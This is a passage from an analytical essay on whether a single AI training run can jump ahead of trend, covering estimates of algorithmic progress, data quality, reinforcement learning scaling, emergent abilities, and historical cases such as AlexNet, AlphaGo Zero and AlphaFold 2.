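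In practice, combining several algorithmic improvements gives a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed the components of small language models one at a time and then all at once. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the combined change gave only 7.9x, presumably because some of the components fix the same weakness. A company that multiplies its researchers' separate gains together will therefore overestimate the improvement in its next model.

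### How fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which the compute needed for a given loss could fall by a constant percentage each year. They estimated that this compute halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that is a 22,000-fold reduction. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so larger runs contributed more than better methods. Ho and colleagues warned that they had never observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and that their model couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

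Later estimates vary a lot. Some researchers, like Ho and colleagues, compare models that companies have released. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this with benchmark scores, and a survey in Epoch AI's newsletter lists similar work by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Others, like Gundlach and colleagues, train models with old and new methods and compare the results. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of recipe and text.

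| Source | Evidence | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Released models, 2012–2023 | about 2.8 |
| Scher | Released models | 16 |
| Epoch AI | Released models, benchmark scores | about 6 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Released models | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 compute | about 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Experiments on small models, 2019–2025 | about 1.6 |

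The experiments give lower figures partly because they leave things out. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data or anything after pretraining, and Patel and Han's largest runs used about one two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. In comparisons of released models, differences between companies can look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Treated as a trend, a fivefold gain each month compounds to a 244-million-fold improvement per year. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* raised a milder version of this objection, pointing out that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute.

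The 2024 paper's first author, Anson Ho, also wrote the survey in Epoch AI's newsletter and acknowledges these weaknesses. The paper assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill argued that this might have inflated the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine, which Ho calls potentially devastating. Ho's best guess is now 10-fold growth a year, including RL and other later stages, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

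This uncertainty has a limited effect on the estimate for a single run. If methods improve 10-fold a year and compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 50-fold, and a new method with a multiplier of 10 is worth seven months of progress. If methods improve only twofold, effective compute grows 10-fold, and the same method is worth a year. As with larger runs, an advantage is worth less time when the field moves faster.

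### Many small gains or a few large ones

The nanoGPT speedrun is the best example of progress through small steps. At one point entrants had cut the training time about 15-fold through 21 innovations, an average speedup of about 14% each. These touched almost every part of the model and its software. A frontier developer can also change its data and chips, which gives it even more places to find small improvements. If most progress comes this way, no single change is worth much, so a single run is unlikely to contain a method that nobody else can match.

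But the contest measures time rather than operations, so it rewards anything that uses the chips more fully. Byrnes notes that in 2024 entrants gained 9% just by moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library they used. He calls such gains optimizations and argues that they always reach a limit, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. When a company buys a bigger cluster, it often has to do this work again just to stay as efficient as before. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some of this repeated work as new algorithms when he estimated fourfold annual progress.

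Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, thinks the core learning methods have improved much less than the headline estimates imply. He puts the total gain from about 2018 to early 2026 at probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This excludes the gain from the transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models have used over that period.

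Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who found that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first was the switch to transformers from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. The second was the Chinchilla correction. At 2023 levels of compute, they estimate the gains as

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else tested) ≈ 3,400

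The first figure is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it across about five orders of magnitude of compute, from models with at most 29 million parameters. Their estimate depends heavily on how well an LSTM would have performed at sizes that nobody has trained. Ho and colleagues used published results to estimate the transformer's multiplier at only 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7.

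The speedrun is consistent with all of this. Its entrants started with a transformer, so they couldn't rediscover it, and a 15-fold speedup could come from a less than tenfold gain in core methods plus some optimizations. Both sides can agree that progress since the transformer has come in small steps, but they disagree about how much those steps add up to and whether another change as large as the transformer is likely.

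Even the transformer represented fewer months of progress than its reputation suggests. In those years, compute doubled about every six months and methods improved 2.8-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 11-fold a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 7.2 equals ten months of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 77 at 2017 levels of compute, or about 21 months. A jump of that size would be large by today's standards, but no single run achieved it, because the first transformers were small and the architecture's advantage grew as developers scaled it up over the following years.

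### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods had become 10 times more efficient each year, they would have improved a million-fold in that time, but Ho points out that the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. Researchers usually call any improvement that compute can't explain "algorithmic progress", and Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it comes from better training text.

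Patel and Han tested this directly. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, they measured a multiplier of 12.0 from replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text, and only 3.7 from replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one. Both changes together gave about a 15-fold improvement, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give, so the gains overlapped. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Compilers of later collections started from far more of the web and used trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

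Patel and Han think their result may not hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful filtering, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also suggest that better model recipes helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A multiplier measured on small models doesn't include this benefit.

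Byrnes gives data a similar role when he checks his own account. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold difference is the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from core methods, 2.5 from optimizations and 8 from data. Only the total is measured, and he chose the four factors to show that his account could be right.

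Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance and needed about 3% of the compute used to train the original. Distillation requires a better model to already exist, so it is much more useful to a company catching up than to the leader. This is one reason to expect a lead gained from a single run to fade.

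### Methods that work better at scale

A single number can describe a method's value only if the method helps equally at every size. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs only C / f(C) compute to match the old method's result at compute C. If f(C) grows with C, the method is scale-dependent.

Suppose method A has a multiplier of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, and this multiplier rises by 50% with every tenfold increase in compute. Method B's multiplier starts at 2.0 and falls by 20% with each tenfold increase.

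| Compute (operations) | Multiplier of A | Multiplier of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10²² | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 13.7 | 0.5 |

A team that only ran experiments at 10²⁰ operations would choose B, and its frontier model would be worse than one trained with the old method. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. If another company trained a frontier model with A, the result would look to outsiders like a sudden breakthrough, even if A had been public for years and had seemed like a minor improvement.

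Scale-dependent methods also distort the measured rate of progress. If the field had adopted transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones, its algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, but not when compared with the previous year's transformers, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Part of the 22,000-fold gain may therefore come from growing compute, and a forecaster who treats the whole gain as separate from that growth may overestimate future progress if the growth slows.

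This is mostly bad news for a small team without a large cluster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at around 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have produced a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. A small team may also fail to recognise a good idea, because the idea's advantage barely shows at the sizes the team can run. And if the team publishes the idea, the companies with the most compute gain the most from it.

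Small experiments can still reveal some of this, because a researcher who trains models at several sizes can check whether the gap between two methods is widening. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs in models with under 30 million parameters. But extrapolating from small models is risky. The mistaken scaling advice of 2020 came partly from experiments on models that were too small.

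Some useful methods are not scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the optimizer Adam had a roughly constant advantage over a simpler rule, and Muon came out of the speedrun. A small team can find improvements like these, but most of them are worth less than a factor of two. To find and profit from a scale-dependent method, a team needs access to a large cluster, though it could be a small team inside a large company.

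### Reinforcement learning as a test case

RL for reasoning is the most important recent example of a new method. Since loss doesn't reflect RL, comparing two finished models with nearly equal loss roughly shows how much RL added. oaoage reports that o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 149 on the AECI, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to RL.

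If an AECI point is worth about as much as an ECI point, those 22 points equal nearly three years of progress at the rate before 2024. The two models came out eleven months apart. But OpenAI released o1 in between, so the gain took more than one step, and the comparison can't separate the effect of RL from that of other changes made after pretraining. Another estimate in Ho's survey is that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10 times the pretraining compute. That estimate relies on science and mathematics benchmarks whose questions have definite answers, where RL should help most.

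RL also depended on earlier progress. A model learns from RL only if some of its attempts succeed, and Millidge argues that RL began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. The method produced a large jump, but it could do so only after years of pretraining by many companies. Once good base models existed, RL added little compute. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the first reasoning models' total training compute at something like 1.01 times that of the base model.

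Ord argued in October 2025 that such gains from so little compute were nearly over. He used charts OpenAI had published of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. Letting the model think for 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute, and a later chart that included o3 roughly fitted this estimate.

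Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more thinking. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking for the same gain, Ord concluded that matching a step with RL would take about a million times more RL compute. The early increases in RL added little to total training compute, but once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

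Ord also found that most of the initial gain came from letting models think for longer, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. A company pays for this extra thinking every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for RL only once.

However, Ho cites a 2025 finding by Khatri and colleagues that better RL algorithms make the training curves steeper, so Ord may have measured the limits of an early training method. Compute may not be the main constraint either. According to Epoch AI, scaling up this stage takes a lot of experimentation and high-quality training data, which developers need time to design and collect. Long answers should also become cheaper. Byrnes accepts an estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality drops about threefold a year, which would offset a 30-fold increase in about three years.

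Ord expected slower progress, but the best ECI score was still rising by about 15 points a year up to June 2026. This doesn't necessarily count against his estimate of how RL scales, because pretraining had started to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain date the change in OpenAI's loss to February 2026. Ivanov's finding that open models kept improving at a fixed loss is better evidence that gains outside pretraining have continued. However, it doesn't show how much of those gains came from more RL compute and how much from better RL algorithms, better training tasks or longer thinking.

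## Why steady gains in prediction can produce sudden abilities

More compute and better methods lower a model's loss by small, fairly predictable amounts, but users care whether the model can fix a bug or prove a theorem. These abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. If they do, a training run could change what AI can do even if its loss is exactly what the trend predicted.

### How small gains add up

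Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict, so a small drop in loss can include large gains on the few tokens that matter. Under the corrected scaling law, increasing training compute from 5.9 × 10²⁵ to 5.9 × 10²⁶ operations lowers the loss by only 0.023. If the whole gain fell on one token in a hundred, at the points where an argument can go wrong, the loss on those tokens would fall by 2.3. That would multiply the probability of the correct token by e^2.3 ≈ 10, for example from 5% to 50%. Real gains are less concentrated, but a change in the second decimal place of the loss can still matter a great deal.

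Long tasks magnify small gains too. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. It succeeds half the time on tasks of length

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Success per step | Success on a 20-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 97% | 54% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
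| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 97% to 99% triples the length of the tasks it can handle, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sets out the two assumptions behind this arithmetic: every step has the same, independent chance of success, and the model never corrects itself. Neither holds exactly. A coding agent that runs tests and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, and a model that builds on its own early errors will do worse. But the basic relationship, that task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, may explain a lot about METR's time horizons. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that errors typically fall as a power of compute. If compute grows exponentially, errors shrink by a constant percentage each year, and the time horizon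 grows exponentially. The time horizon can therefore keep doubling while the reliability of each step improves at an ordinary pace.

The arithmetic makes progress steep but not instantaneous. If the error per step halves every year, starting from 20%, success on the 20-step task goes from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% over four years. Someone testing a new model every month would see a gradual rise, but if a company releases a flagship model every two years, its success rate could go from 12% to 60% in one release.

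### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues started the main debate about sudden abilities in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They collected tasks on which performance was no better than chance until the models reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If that is how abilities develop, a developer can't foresee them by testing small models, because small models all look equally incapable.

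Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that sudden jumps usually come from how the tasks are scored. Many tasks gave credit only for a fully correct answer. A model that gets each digit of a sum right with probability p gets an n-digit answer right with probability about pⁿ, so its score can stay near zero for a long time while p improves steadily. With partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), citing Schaeffer, puts the exceptions at 8% of the datasets with the sharpest rises in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

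A current model's drop in performance on longer tasks can look large or small depending on the metric. In one part of *StepBench* (2026), models receive all the steps of a real-world procedure and have to put them in order. GPT-5.6-sol gets 86.8% of two-step procedures exactly right, but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. A partial-credit score, based on how much of the order one would have to change, falls only from 86.8 to 76.6.

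Which measure is better depends on the task. You can often swap two steps of a recipe without harm, so partial credit is fairer there. But a program with one wrong line may not run at all, and money sent to an almost correct account number goes to a stranger. Here the all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, and its sharp rise is real. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, quotes an older remark that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard test text. That seems right about the impact, but it doesn't refute Schaeffer's argument, which was about how models learn.

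A smooth measure can also give early warning. If the probability of the correct digit is climbing, researchers can expect the score on whole sums to rise sharply later. But calculating that probability requires a known correct answer, and nobody has one for an unsolved problem in mathematics or a plan that could succeed in many different ways.

### Luck in the training run

Both sides of that debate assumed that a model's size largely determines its abilities. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training a model many times with the same size, data and method but a different random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the model's random starting parameter values and the random order of its training data.

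In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned to add longer numbers and models that had not, with few in between. Performance for a single seed across model sizes could show either a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on which cluster each run happened to land in.

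Increasing model size mainly raised the chance that a training run would succeed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, although the most common result jumped abruptly from failure to success. Highly successful runs first appeared in networks with three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. So Wei was right that some abilities need a minimum size, but a chart based on one run per size can put that minimum much too high.

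Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The clusters were therefore not a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

Training real language models hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so for those they used a shortcut. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open Chinese models, replaced the final layers with random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. For the model with half a billion parameters, the results were:

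| Share of multiple-choice questions in the training data | Result across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs score near zero |
| 10% | One cluster near zero, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All runs score around 25% or above |

Random guessing scores 25% on this test, so the models from the successful runs had mainly learned to answer in the required format. That is a modest ability, and the experiment shows more about how runs diverge than about sudden intelligence. But the training losses of the same 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, so nobody could have told from the loss alone which models had learned the format.

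This gives the strong claim some support. Suppose a run of a given size has a 60% chance of learning some skill. If two companies each train one such model with identical compute, data and methods, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that only one of the models will learn the skill. The company that trained it will seem to have made a breakthrough, and may well believe it has, since it trained only one model.

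The support is limited to individual skills, though. If a model has an independent 60% chance of learning each of 100 skills, it will typically learn between 55 and 65 of them. Luck would decide which skills it has, but a broad index such as ECI would barely change. Rivals can also correct bad luck fairly easily. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped failing when it was trained on more multiple-choice questions, and the version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded consistently on the 10% mixture. A company that sees a competitor's model do something new can add relevant data or wait for its own next, larger model. Nobody knows how much luck matters at the frontier, because no developer has trained 80 copies of a frontier model.

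### Forecasting abilities before a run

Besides forecasting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI tried to forecast its performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. On a logarithmic scale, going from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before most attempts succeed. Even so, larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

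Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, extended the idea to twelve popular benchmarks. After correcting for lucky guesses, they found that accuracy followed

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. Accuracy could then go from 0.2% to 4%, 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%, which looks like a sudden ability followed by a plateau, although the formula is smooth throughout. The 20-step task behaves in the same way, because −ln(p²⁰) is just 20 × (−ln p). If −ln p falls as a power of compute, so does the same quantity for the whole task.

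The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was just two percentage points, but if compute grows fivefold a year, the predictions reach only about 14 months ahead. The researchers also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy. The method therefore can't forecast the abilities that would surprise people, which are those that no small model shows yet.

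*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. On the rest, performance jumped, fell as models grew, changed direction, or had no clear trend.

Training data explains part of the disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work by Mayilvahanan and others in which loss closely tracked ability across model sizes, architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Qin and colleagues also found that average benchmark results followed a single curve against loss, whether the models trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. On tests too hard for their small models, they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. But *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared open models trained on different data and found that models with the same loss could differ considerably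 on particular tasks.

Frontier developers regularly change their training data, because better text also improves their models. Forecasts of abilities are therefore more reliable for a larger version of last year's model than for a model trained on a much better mix of text.

Later training adds more uncertainty. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in how strongly pretraining had penalised large parameter values. After further training on reasoning tasks, models with similar pretraining loss sometimes performed differently, and a few with lower loss did worse. This suggests giving small models some of the later training before judging them. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and others in which abilities appeared in smaller models after researchers trained them specifically on the task. A developer could use this method to find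 out which abilities are close to appearing, even if it can't predict exactly which run will produce them.

### Mathematics at a loss of 0.76

OpenAI's figures, published in November 2026, are the best public record of which abilities appeared at which loss. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that as loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models, OpenAI's models gained fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently the ability to solve open problems in mathematics. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

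A loss of 0.76 means a geometric average probability of 47% for the correct next token, up from 40% for GPT-4. At 0.69, it would be 50%. These differences look tiny, but the difference in mathematics was enormous. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. By an AI-generated ranking, the results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and at least three were Fields Medal-level work. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so OpenAI didn't need the swarms of 10,000 agents it had used before.

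Counting solved problems makes progress look more sudden than it is. Mathematics has the same all-or-nothing scoring as the 20-step task, because a proof with one gap that nobody can close counts for nothing. A model with a 0.01% chance of solving each of the 4,000 problems would probably have solved none, and a model with a 1% chance would have solved about 40. OpenAI's model got results on about 9%. The chance of success could have grown a hundredfold before anyone outside the company noticed.

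The mathematical results also depended on RL, whose effect loss doesn't measure, so 0.76 isn't a fixed threshold for mathematical ability. With better RL, the results might have come at a loss of 0.80, and with worse RL they might not have come at 0.76. The number also can't be compared with other companies' loss figures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He points to a real weakness in using loss to predict what a run will do, though his remark is slightly unfair to outside forecasters, who had never seen the numbers. OpenAI's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same weakness, because it specifies a range of losses but no ability, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it.

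### A jump in progress or a jump in consequences

A model can be ahead of the trend without letting people do anything new. GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than the trend predicted for its release date, but it set no record on ECI. A model can also be exactly on trend and make practical a long task that nobody would have given to its predecessor. The second model is no jump at all when measured in years of progress, but its consequences could be much larger.

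The strong claim depends on how soon rivals would follow. Suppose the error per step halves every year, and the leading developer has just reached 3%, so its model succeeds on the 20-step task 54% of the time. A rival two months behind has an error rate of about 3.4% and succeeds 50% of the time. Both companies' models become useful for the task at almost the same time. Users who remember last year's models will see a dramatic change, but removing the leader's run would delay it by only two months.

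A short lead at such a moment can still have permanent effects. Only one company can be first to prove a theorem, and an attacker who finds a serious flaw in widely used software two months before the defenders may have enough time to do lasting damage. The effects depend on who has the ability first and what they do with it, so nobody can predict them from measures of loss. A government worried about a dangerous ability therefore has to test for it directly, even when a developer's loss matches its forecast.

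A striking result such as the 372 theorems gives forecasters little evidence, on its own, of a break in the trend, because steady progress could have produced it by crossing a threshold. A real break would also appear in the underlying measure, and in this case it did. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

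## Past systems tested against the claim

Older AI systems have been around long enough for us to see what they led to. Eight cover most of the famous cases: AlexNet, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, AlphaFold 2, GPT-3, GPT-4, o1 and GPT-4.5. For each one, it helps to know how many people built it, how long the run took, what hardware it used, how far the result exceeded the earlier trend, what prior work it drew on, and how soon someone else matched it.

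These answers are rough, partly because an author list may include people who only tested the finished model and omit those who built the cluster. Seven of the eight systems are also famous because they succeeded, so they show what a run can do but can't be used to estimate how often runs have such effects.

### AlexNet

AlexNet comes closest to the strong claim. Two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Each program sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, gives the best error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet's as 16.4%.

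The run was tiny by today's standards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold to gamers for about $500 each. The winning entry averaged the predictions of five such networks, so it took five runs, but a single network, with an error rate of 18.2%, would still have won easily.

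The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between the first two contests. Extending that line gives 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet did 7 points better, which is about three years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives three years by this measure, but four if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate and six if it is measured by the reciprocal. AI Impacts finds those two measures more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. None of the three figures is close to the ten years that AI Impacts counts as large, and two contests are weak evidence of a trend.

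Nearly everything in AlexNet already existed. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, dated from the 1980s. Other researchers had collected ImageNet's 15 million photographs and paid online workers to label them. The simple activation function that let the network train several times faster came from a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton. Hinton's group had recently developed dropout, which randomly switches off half the neurons in a layer during training so that the network memorises less. Krizhevsky and colleagues mainly contributed a fast program for running such networks on graphics cards, and the decision to train the largest one that two cards could hold. They expected that simply waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets would improve their results.

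Without AlexNet, the ImageNet record would not have improved in 2012. Rival teams had the same photographs and could buy the same graphics cards, but the best of them had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The record probably would have improved soon afterward, though. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already won smaller image-recognition contests in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards, and somebody was likely to try the same thing on ImageNet within a year or two.

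The bigger change was in what other researchers did next. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that AlexNet was the only deep learning entry in 2012, and that there were none in the two years before. In 2013, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all did. The contest also grew, with 24 teams in 2013 compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. At least eight of the 24 beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate, helped by code Krizhevsky had released. One of the eight was Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone and got 13.6%.

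The best error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. That is about five points a year, twice the earlier pace, even though each further point should be harder to gain. AlexNet was therefore a moderate jump, and the much faster progress that followed was the work of dozens of other teams.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

A fairly small team at DeepMind had access to far more hardware. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) lists 17 authors. It describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. One version trained for three days and then won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A larger version trained for 40 days.

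The 100–0 score makes the jump look larger than it was, because AlphaGo Lee was no longer DeepMind's best program. That was AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against top professionals around New Year 2017. It lost to the larger AlphaGo Zero by 89–11. The paper's ratings, on the Elo scale used in chess, show the whole sequence:

| Program | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 |
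| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 (publication) | 5,185 |

DeepMind gained about 1,700 points in the 15 months from Fan to Master. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master would have taken less than three months, but it came nine months later. AlphaGo Zero was therefore not ahead of DeepMind's own trend in playing strength. *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions that researchers were already working on the redesign while they prepared Master for its matches, so it was not a sudden idea either. The new feature was that the program no longer needed records of human games.

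AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists the training hardware as 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own AI chips), which generated the practice games, and 64 second-generation TPUs, which trained the network. The figure of four TPUs that people sometimes cite refers to the machine AlphaZero used to play matches.

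AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of practice games, or 20,000 chip-hours. A researcher with four such chips would have needed about seven months. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, a margin of about 100 rating points. Critics objected that the opponent was a year-old version of Stockfish playing under unusual time limits.

Others reproduced AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero from the published descriptions. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo, which beat strong professionals, on 2,000 graphics chips and released it in May 2018, less than seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. In chess, volunteers pooled their home computers to train Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer championship in May 2019, 17 months after AlphaZero. The idea was easy to reproduce once DeepMind had published it, but the volunteers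 needed much longer to gather enough computing power.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Every two years, a blind contest called CASP tests such programs on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in placing a protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

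The 2021 *Nature* paper by Jumper and colleagues has 34 authors, 19 of whom contributed equally. The final training run took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores. A university with a good computing centre could easily have done this, so the final run, at least, did not depend on DeepMind's wealth in the way AlphaZero's did.

The size of AlphaFold 2's jump depends on which trend it is compared with. CASP scores predictions from 0 to 100. For the hardest proteins, the winner's median score had stayed at around 40 or below for a decade before the first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 then reached 87. At the rate of progress before 2018, that score would have taken many more decades to reach, or would never have come if there was no progress at all. But if the trend includes the first AlphaFold, scores were rising by nine or ten points a year, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 about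 one year early.

DeepMind had inherited its dataset from biologists, who had been depositing measured protein structures in the public Protein Data Bank since 1971. The bank held about 170,000 structures, and measuring a single one could take years of laboratory work. Other researchers had shown how to infer which parts of a protein touch each other by comparing related sequences from many species.

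However, every competitor had access to the same data and ideas, yet their errors were three times as large. This makes AlphaFold 2 the best evidence for the second premise, that the jump came from the project and not from inputs that others shared. David Baker's group at the University of Washington was the first to come close, with RoseTTAFold in June 2021, about seven months after the contest. By then, the group had seen DeepMind outline its approach. Independent researchers fully matched AlphaFold 2 with OpenFold in 2022, after DeepMind had released its code. Without the DeepMind team, reaching this accuracy could easily have taken several years longer. AlphaFold 2 changed the trajectory of structural biology but had much less effect on general-purpose AI.

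### GPT-3 and GPT-4

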